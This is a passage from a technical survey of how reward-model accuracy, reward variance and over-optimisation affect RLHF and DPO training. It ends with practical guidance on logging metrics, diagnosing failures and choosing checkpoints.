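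The choice of prompts for measuring accuracy also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs reached at most 0.34. With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the responses to others. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

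### The "accuracy paradox"

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues of earlier sections.) They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older Google model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. All were based on Longformer, a network for long texts, and were trained for anywhere from two steps to several thousand. On each task, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

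| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the model that judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so "highly accurate" here means wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. With a judge that is wrong that often, it is hard to tell which of two similar policies is better. Also, when many reward models are compared, the most accurate one will seldom train the top-scoring policy, even if accuracy helps, because chance differences between runs are enough to put another model ahead.

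The proposed explanation is that moderately accurate reward models give more suitable rewards and prevent overfitting, but the pattern of rewards differs by task. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness. It is hard to see a common mechanism behind these differences.

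The study is a reasonable counterexample to the belief that the most accurate reward model always trains the best policy, but it doesn't support preferring moderately accurate reward models in general. Chen and colleagues list the single dataset, the T5 models and the single reward-model architecture as limitations.

### Reward variance

A firmer reason why accuracy can mislead is that it depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, whereas the size of each reinforcement learning update depends on how far apart they are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this through *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy generates for a prompt.

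The simplest case is a policy with a separate adjustable logit $\theta_i$ for each possible response. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score under the policy, then the gradient of the average score is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

A response gains when it scores above the average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often. Because no probability exceeds 1, the squared length of the whole gradient can't exceed the reward variance:

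$$\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(r_i - \bar r)^2 \;\leq\; \sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)^2 = \text{Var}(r)$$

When the variance is close to zero, so is the gradient, and the policy hardly moves.

In an invented example, three equally likely responses are truly worth 0, 0.5 and 1. A narrow reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. A wide one scores them 0, 0.9 and 0.8.

| | Narrow: score | Narrow: gradient | Wide: score | Wide: gradient |
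|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response (worth 0) | 0.50 | −0.003 | 0 | −0.189 |
| Fair response (worth 0.5) | 0.51 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.111 |
| Good response (worth 1) | 0.52 | +0.003 | 0.8 | +0.078 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | | 2 of 3 | |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | | 0.16 | |

The policy's average true quality starts at 0.500. One gradient step of size 1 raises it to 0.501 with the narrow model and to 0.542 with the wide one, although the wide model gets a pair wrong. After nine steps, it is 0.510 with the narrow model and 0.636 with the wide one.

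The wide model's advantage doesn't last, because it scores the fair response highest. Further training moves probability from the good response to the fair one, and average quality falls back towards 0.5. With the narrow model, the policy takes about 130 steps to reach an average quality of 0.636, but it then keeps improving. Which reward model trains the better policy therefore depends on when training stops, and developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts.

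Multiplying a reward model's scores by 50 raises their variance without changing any rankings, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance is a real problem when it remains after this rescaling. This can happen when most of a model's score range separates fluent answers from gibberish, which the policy no longer writes.

They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least of the order of

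$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The theorem covers policies that write token by token, as language models do. Most of the work in the proof goes into showing that the gradient can't start small and then grow quickly. A second theorem, for policies with a separate logit per response, goes to the extreme. For any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long and an almost completely inaccurate one that works quickly. The inaccurate one can get nearly every pair wrong as long as it scores one good response far above everything else.

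To test this on language models, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy (Pythia-2.8B) rather than UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
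|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With more training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

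Those correlations appear to be computed from only six reward models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative signs are partly a result of the experiment's design. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The squeezed model provides the clearest evidence, because it differs from the ground truth only in the spread of its scores. The table also shows that someone choosing among the five trained models by their accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the one with the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses.

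### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The same reward model can produce high variance in its scores for one policy and almost none for another. Suppose a reward model scores answers about cleaning a kettle mainly by whether they warn against using bleach. A policy that includes the warning half the time gets a strong training signal. A policy that always includes it receives nearly the same score for every answer and learns little, even though the scores are correct.

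Razin and colleagues make this precise in a third theorem, using two reward models that each favour a different good response. Training with either model is fast for policies that sometimes write its favoured response and arbitrarily slow for policies that almost never do. In their experiments with Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies and four public reward models, the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. High variance doesn't help if a reward model gives worse responses higher scores. The least accurate of the four, with a RewardBench score of 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and raised its own reward the most, but without a matching gain in true quality.

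*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Princeton group, shows that wrong scores on responses the policy almost never writes have a negligible effect, because the gradient multiplies each score by the response's probability. Some errors even help. For example, a policy might write a mediocre response (worth 0.6) 50% of the time, a worthless one (worth 0) 48% of the time and an excellent one (worth 1) 2% of the time. With correct scores, the gradient is 0.14 on the mediocre response and 0.014 on the excellent one, so training mainly raises the probability of the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, only the excellent response becomes more likely.

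Ordinary accuracy counts all of these errors equally. Shang and colleagues built versions that weight each incorrect ranking by the harm it is expected to do. These versions usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the quality of the trained policy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Their theory assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a simplified policy.

### Normalising rewards within a group

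Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which seems designed to remove the effect of low variance. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and rescales their rewards before the update. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual formula for the rescaled reward, or *advantage*:

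$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If a group contains one of each response from the three-response example, the narrow model's advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the wide model's are −1.41, 0.83 and 0.58. The updates are now about equally large, and because the narrow model ranks the responses correctly, one step raises average quality to 0.632 with it, compared with 0.593 with the wide model. In this noise-free case, normalisation removes the disadvantage of low variance and reverses the result.

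*SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that when all the rewards in a group are equal, standard implementations set every advantage to zero, so the group contributes nothing to learning. With pass-or-fail rewards, this happens whenever the policy's responses to a prompt all pass or all fail.

Noise is a more common problem. Suppose that irrelevant details of wording shift each score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The true differences then account for only a seventh of the variance in the narrow model's scores, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the noise along with those differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error of the normalised gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving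 out this division improved win rates on two benchmarks and made the responses more varied.

Normalisation therefore helps when a reward model's small score differences are correct and makes things worse when they are mostly error. A perfectly accurate model would benefit. Real reward models, which rank the policy's own responses correctly perhaps 60% to 66% of the time in the experiment above, are probably closer to the second case on many prompts. The main runs by Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the spread, so their results on speed shouldn't be assumed to hold for GRPO without testing, though they did use GRPO in some of the experiments with different policies.

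### When the policy moves away from the test responses

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stays the same during RLHF, even as the responses it has to score change. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs, froze it, and used it to label pairs of new responses from a policy that learned from those labels with the DPO loss. At intervals, they measured how often the frozen model agreed with the true reward on the policy's latest pairs, excluding ties.

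Most of the tasks were artificial, so the true reward could be computed. In one, the policy had to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a 50-word text. In another, it had to solve arithmetic expressions step by step. The frozen model's accuracy generally declined during training, most clearly on these two tasks, and at some points it was about 50%, no better than chance.

Part of this decline may come from the test getting harder. Once a policy solves most expressions, its two attempts at one expression will often be close in quality, and close pairs are difficult for any reward model to rank. The method that gives the paper its name collects a small number of new true labels during training and updates the reward model with them. On the same new responses, the updated model's accuracy stayed well above chance and sometimes improved, while the original model's accuracy lagged behind.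 Harder pairs therefore can't explain the whole decline, and the old labels weren't enough to teach the original model to rank the new responses.

A frozen reward model can still improve the policy before its accuracy falls. Policies trained with one ended with higher true reward than ordinary DPO policies on all four artificial tasks. For example, they scored 33.2 against 12 when the goal was to use many different nouns. In a more realistic chat setting, where another reward model defined the true reward, updating the policy's reward model improved accuracy early in training, but by less than on the artificial tasks. The artificial tasks mostly used a model with 125 million parameters and rewards that a policy can push to strange extremes, so they probably exaggerate how quickly a chat reward model loses accuracy.

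### Over-optimisation curves

Distribution shift helps explain a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured in detail: as a policy optimises a proxy reward, true quality first rises and then falls. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formula that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to DPO. With best-of-n sampling, it followed

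$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The authors settled on the formula with data up to that point, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and it held.

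Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Quadrupling the data helped a lot, but repeating the same data four times didn't help. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

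Some shortfall is unavoidable with any imperfect proxy. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. Each extra unit of proxy reward brings only a share $\lambda$ of a unit of true reward. Wen and colleagues relate $\lambda$ to the accuracy $A$ through an integral that they solve numerically, but it has an exact solution:

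$$\lambda = \sin^2\big(180^\circ \times (A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

If this were the only kind of error, accuracy would predict over-optimisation exactly, and true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so other errors must be involved, such as responses that score highly because of a flaw in the proxy. Wen and colleagues also found that proxies of similar accuracy behaved very differently. With one gold standard, true reward hardly declined under heavy optimisation, but with another it declined for nearly every proxy.

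Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

This argument treats optimisation as picking the best of $m$ random draws. If the draws come from a normal distribution, the best lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. The comparison data limits how many responses the proxy can rank reliably, and the KL budget limits how selective the policy can be, so the tighter limit determines the possible gain. Raising the KL budget beyond what the data can support adds no gain and risks over-optimisation.

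They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. A fit proportional to $M$ reached only 0.571. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

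The two studies are compatible, since Aouad and colleagues also find that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence until the amount of data limits it. But their law describes the best attainable gain and doesn't by itself imply the fall that Gao and colleagues measured beyond the peak. Nor can it yet be used to set the KL budget for a real run, because the full formula multiplies $M$ by a factor for how much comparisons on one prompt inform another, and nobody knows that factor in practice. Another obstacle is that Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, whereas Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

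### Reward-model benchmarks

Accuracy predicts best-of-n results more reliably because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores and draws its candidates from a policy that doesn't change. The spread of the scores doesn't matter, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In the three-response example, best-of-n sampling would select the good response with the narrow model and the fair response with the wide one.

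Results from the newer benchmarks mostly support this. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that scored higher on it gave larger best-of-n improvements in code and mathematics. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between its scores and best-of-n results but describes the benchmark as only a "helpful signal" for PPO.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% rather than the 50% expected in a pairwise test. A model that won each of the three comparisons 90% of the time, independently, would get 73% of these items right. Scores are about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best model in the paper reached 84.1%. These figures can't be compared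 with pairwise accuracies from other sources. The sixth domain covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right ones. Few other benchmark scores take account of how far apart the rewards are.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF. This reversal is less surprising among top models, whose scores differ little, than it would be across the full range of scores. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the results of training with its own rankings and those of two other benchmarks for personal preferences.

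| Source | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, ten related reward models | rank correlation 0.75 | rank correlation 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | strong correlation | "helpful signal" |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, its own benchmark | rank correlation 0.26 | rank correlation 0.37 |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, the two others | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.03 and 0.14 |

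The correlations in the last two rows are low, but they come from a ranking of only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these figures don't show whether a relation exists.

Malik and colleagues also found that PPO results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy are trained from different base models, so the highest-scoring reward model isn't necessarily the right one for a given policy. This agrees with the theorem on policy dependence, but it could also happen because the two models learned from different kinds of text.

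*R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of producing just a score. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Neither the benchmark accuracies nor the reward curves showed this difference, which appeared only when the researchers tested the policies.

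## What to log during a run and how to choose a checkpoint

Preference accuracy is a quick way to find out whether training works at all, but choosing a checkpoint also requires samples from the policy and a person or automated judge to evaluate them. The quickest checks should come first, because a broken chat template or a held-out set that overlaps with the training data makes every later number misleading.

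### Before training

A useful first check is to read about 30 pairs with the labels hidden, pick the better response in each, and compare the picks with the labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a careful reader should still agree with about 22 of the 30. Agreement with only 8 suggests that the data loader has swapped the chosen and rejected columns. This mistake is hard to find later because, if the columns are swapped in both the training and held-out sets, accuracy rises normally while the model learns to write worse responses.

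Some preference pairs contain two identical responses, and the model can't learn from them. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." Identical responses have identical implicit rewards, so the margin stays at zero and the gradients cancel. TRL counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response has a strictly higher reward, so it counts these pairs as wrong for the whole run. If 2% of the held-out pairs have identical responses, accuracy can't exceed 98%, even if all the other labels are perfect.

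The next check is to convert one processed batch back into text and read it. According to Hugging Face, TRL automatically applies the model's chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) to datasets in conversational format. It doesn't do this for datasets of plain strings, so a chat model may train on prompts that look different from the ones it will receive in use. The tool-calling study in an earlier section shows how much a mismatched prompt can harm results.

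The same batch shows whether the software cuts off long responses. Truncation affects the longer response more often, which is usually the chosen one, and it can remove the passage that made that response better. If only a few pairs exceed the limit, it is simpler to drop them. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports no harm to long-context performance from limiting TeleChat2's DPO data to samples shorter than 8,192 tokens. For models that also take images, Hugging Face recommends turning truncation off because it can delete the tokens that represent the image.

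The next step is to remove from the held-out set any prompts and responses that also appear in the training set, and then to compute how often the chosen response is the longer one in the remaining pairs. If it is longer in 66% of them, a policy with an accuracy of 68% may have learned little besides a preference for longer responses.

Finally, it helps to save sample responses from the starting model, which provide a baseline for response length and can serve as the comparison responses for win rates. You can also compare them with the responses in the preference pairs to see whether the model writes anything like those. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* warns that a sharp mismatch between the model's responses and those in the pairs leads to strange behaviour, and suggests either a light round of supervised fine-tuning first or pairs sampled from the model itself.

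### What to measure during the run

| Measure | Extra cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy, margin, chosen and rejected rewards | none | whether the model is learning, and which response drives the margin |
| Accuracy and margin on 500 held-out pairs | under a minute | memorisation |
| Response length | one sample for each of 400 prompts | a drift towards longer answers |
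| KL divergence | the same samples, scored by the policy and the reference model | distance from the reference model |
| Win rate | the same samples, plus a judge | changes in the quality of what the policy writes |
| Accuracy on fresh on-policy pairs | a second sample per prompt, plus a judge | whether the implicit reward can rank the policy's current responses |
| General benchmarks | hours | lost knowledge or skills |

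*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that a training step on 32 pairs took about 10 seconds, so one pass through 60,000 pairs would take a little over 5 hours. Evaluating one model on AlpacaEval took 10 to 30 minutes, and the other benchmarks took about 6 hours on a single GPU. Judging 400 responses, about half of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, at eight points during the pass would add between 40 minutes and 2 hours. The evaluations should be closest together early in the run, since the win rate can peak within the first pass.

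Held-out accuracy takes much less compute to measure. TRL can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, in advance, so each evaluation needs only the policy's. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, scoring 500 pairs takes about as long as four training steps.

Dividing the chosen reward by beta gives the change in the chosen response's log-probability. A few tokens can make the average fall a long way. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and found that most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the worst-affected token in a response typically lost about 10. A fall of 30 nats could therefore come from three tokens in an otherwise unchanged response. The median change per token is also worth logging, because a general decline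 would lower it and a few outliers would not.

TRL also logs `entropy`, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It should fall sharply if a single junk token takes over, as in the ECHO runs, and rise if probability spreads thinly over the vocabulary.

The samples that a judge reads for the win rate can also be used to estimate the KL divergence. The figure will be much smaller if the software reports it per token rather than per response.

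Accuracy on fresh pairs is the hardest of these measures to interpret. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the implicit reward counts as correct if it ranks them the same way. In earlier experiments, even policies that wrote good responses ranked their own samples no better than chance, so a score near 50% isn't evidence of a fault. A drop from a higher level is more informative. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports that this accuracy collapsed during on-policy DPO as the policy's responses became nearly indistinguishable. Letting the judge declare ties helps identify this cause, because ties will become more common as the responses converge. If ties don't become more common, the policy may have moved to responses that its implicit reward can't rank.

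### Common patterns and their causes

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 50%, loss near 0.693 | learning rate too low, or labels without a consistent pattern | train repeatedly on a few dozen pairs | raise the learning rate if the model can't fit them; otherwise improve the labels or add more |
| Held-out accuracy near 50%, held-out loss far above 0.693 | memorised noise, or different labelling rules in the two sets | have the same raters relabel a sample from each set | fix the labels or the split |
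| Normal accuracy, but win rate falls from the start | reversed labels in both sets, or the wrong chat template | read pairs with the labels hidden; decode a batch | fix the data and restart |
| Very high accuracy from the first steps | length or formatting cues, or leaked pairs | length-only baseline; accuracy on pairs of similar length; search for shared prompts | remove leaked pairs and balance the cue |
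| Flat accuracy, stable chosen probability, growing margin | rejected responses are losing probability | win rate at two checkpoints | continue while the win rate rises |
| Flat accuracy, falling chosen probability, steady or rising win rate | probability is moving to responses of similar quality | read samples; measure KL divergence | continue, but judge samples more often |
| Flat accuracy, falling chosen probability, falling win rate | over-optimisation | read samples; run general benchmarks | return to an earlier checkpoint and train more gently |
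| Flat accuracy, growing response length | the policy has learned to favour length | length-corrected win rate | balance the lengths in the pairs |

Accuracy of 90% after a few dozen steps deserves a check, because the policy has had little time to learn anything subtle. A user-supplied reference model can also produce such high accuracy this early. High accuracy alone isn't suspicious, since small reward models can reach 88% on UltraFeedback.

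If relabelling shows that many labels are wrong, the most direct fix is to correct them. If that is too expensive, you can use TRL's `robust` loss, which takes the estimated share of flipped labels as a setting. It can reduce the harm wrong labels do to training, but it doesn't correct the held-out labels, so measured accuracy still has the same ceiling.

Accuracy and margin can't distinguish between the three patterns in which chosen probability is stable or falling. Among the tool-calling configurations that Tang tested, a positive chosen reward was more informative than either. But the chosen reward can fall substantially while still positive. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, DPO's chosen reward rose at first, then declined markedly after step 1,000. It ended at about +2, with the rejected reward at −25, so checking only for negative values would have missed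 the decline.

### Three checkpoints

Suppose a DPO run with a beta of 0.1 produces these checkpoints, and a judge compares each one with the starting model on the same 400 prompts.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| Average margin | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Change in chosen log-probability (nats) | −5 | −30 | −110 |
| Change in rejected log-probability (nats) | −13 | −51 | −160 |
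| Win rate | 61% | 64% | 52% |
| Standard error of win rate | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 2.5 points |

The figures for the rejected response follow from the others. A margin of 5.0 at a beta of 0.1 means that the chosen response has gained 50 nats relative to the rejected one. Since the chosen response has lost 110 nats, the rejected one must have lost 160.

With 500 held-out pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so accuracy is no basis for choosing among the three checkpoints. Checkpoint 3 has the largest margin but the worst win rate.

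If we treat two win rates $W_1$ and $W_2$ on $N$ prompts as independent, their difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{W_1(1-W_1) + W_2(1-W_2)}{N}}$$

For checkpoints 1 and 2, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points. Their win rates differ by 3 points, or 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Checkpoint 3 is 12 points below checkpoint 2, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The decline is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. Checkpoint 3's win rate can't be distinguished from the 50% that the starting model would score against itself. Using the same prompts for all the checkpoints usually makes these comparisons somewhat more precise than the formula gives.

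If the true difference in win rate is 3 points, separating checkpoints 1 and 2 by two standard errors would take about 2,100 prompts. Having the judge compare their responses directly would take fewer prompts. Under Bradley-Terry, win rates of 61% and 64% against the same opponent imply that checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 about 53% of the time, and about 1,000 prompts would be enough to put that rate two standard errors above 50%.

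Without more judging, checkpoint 2 is the natural choice if only the win rate matters, because its estimated win rate is higher. Checkpoint 1 is safer if the model must also retain knowledge and skills that the judge's prompts don't test, because its probabilities have changed much less. Running the general benchmarks on only these two checkpoints saves compute.

The winning checkpoint then needs a final test on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, too high. If 16 checkpoints all had a true win rate of 60%, and each was measured on 400 prompts with independent errors, the highest measured win rate would average about 64%.

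### How developers choose checkpoints

Many developers use rules that take less work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with DPO and kept the checkpoint with the best validation loss, generally the one after the first pass through the data. This rule avoids the worst effects of a long run but can still select a poor checkpoint. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) ran DPO on several base models and found that win rates rose during the first few passes and then dropped substantially. Stopping at the best evaluation loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint.

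The reward margin measures different things depending on which pairs it is computed on. On a fixed set of pairs, it can keep growing while the policy gets worse, and in Tang's results the run with the largest margin did the most damage. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* also kept the checkpoint with the largest margin, but computed it on freshly sampled pairs. That margin shrinks when the responses become too alike to separate, so a fall from its peak can indicate lost diversity, though it doesn't show whether the responses are good.

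*Thomson* (2026) had a different aim, because its model was to go through reinforcement learning after DPO. It logged both the DPO loss and a supervised loss over two DPO stages, during which accuracy and margin increased. It then assessed the model with reward@k, the reward a model can attain in $k$ attempts at a task. The tasks were of the kind planned for reinforcement learning, with prompts held out of the DPO stages. The final checkpoint did better than the initial one for every $k$ and every group of tasks.

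A checkpoint that will go on to reinforcement learning should be judged on several attempts per task, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good responses that the policy sometimes writes. Suppose one checkpoint always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. The first scores higher with one attempt per task. With eight attempts, it still solves 60%, but the second solves 99.6% at least once on average, so reinforcement learning has good responses to reinforce on nearly every task. A checkpoint that is going straight to users should be judged on single responses.

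### Stopping earlier and training more gently

Stopping earlier requires no change to the loss, but the developer has to save checkpoints and evaluate them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries finished with a win rate of 49.2%, down from a best of 52.3%. The best figure is slightly inflated because it is the highest of several measurements. The choice of checkpoint mattered far more for a reinforcement learning method in the same comparison, whose win rate fell from 55.8% to 21.0%.

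Early stopping doesn't guarantee that chosen responses keep their probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* found severe displacement in a significant share of the chosen responses after a single pass.

If quality peaks very early or the text breaks down, beta and the learning rate are the next things to change. In *Cultivating Pluralism*, the 70-billion-parameter model collapsed in one setting with a beta of 0.05, ending its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself. The researchers raised beta to 0.2 for that setting. Their learning rate of 0.00002 may have contributed to the collapse, since it was 40 times the one used for TeleChat2.

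*Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) used MATH-500, a set of math problems, to compare three combinations of beta and learning rate that had the same product. At the start of DPO, the size of an update depends on that product.

| Beta | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | highest peak, then collapse |
| 0.01 | 0.0000001 | stable, with a peak of about 80.3% of problems solved |
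| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | stable, with a peak of about 78.3% of problems solved |

In the run that collapsed, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply at the same time. Training with a higher beta was more stable but reached a lower peak. The learning rate also differed by a factor of 100 between the first and last runs, so beta may not explain the whole difference.

Published learning rates vary widely. Thinking Machines suggests 0.000001 to 0.00001, and Hugging Face gives about 0.00001 for training adapters (small sets of added weights). The developers of TeleChat2 used 0.0000005 for one pass with a beta of 0.1, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used the same beta and peak learning rate for two passes. Batch size and the number of trained weights also affect how far the policy moves, so each of these settings is a starting point for a short trial.

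### Keeping the chosen response likely

Several remedies change the loss so that the policy can't lower it as easily by making both responses less likely. The simplest adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The TeleChat2 report uses a weight $\alpha$ of 0.2 and describes the extra term as crucial for performance. TRL can combine the two losses through its settings, but the effect of a given weight depends on whether the software sums the log-probability over a response or averages it per token.

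The term can hold the chosen probability almost constant. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined it with a length-normalised version of DPO. The chosen reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while the rejected reward fell to −14.2, so almost all of the margin came from the rejected response. Because the study had no run without the term, it doesn't show how far the chosen reward would otherwise have fallen.

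If the supervised term's weight, $\alpha$, is too large, preference training becomes supervised fine-tuning again. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that when $\alpha$ is large enough to correct DPO's decline fully, the supervised term dominates the updates and tends to move the policy away from the reference model. The effect on quality is also unclear. Barla and colleagues compared three methods by their win rates against the initial model, each at its best point in training.

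| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a supervised term | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| DPO with a chi-squared penalty on drift | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| PEPO, an ensemble of DPO models | 76.1% | 87.2% |

PEPO trains two or three adapters on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. Its win rates levelled off during training instead of falling. Generation is slower because every adapter has to score each token, and the result isn't a single checkpoint that a developer can train further.

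DPO-Positive penalises a chosen response only when it has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities since the start of training. The loss is

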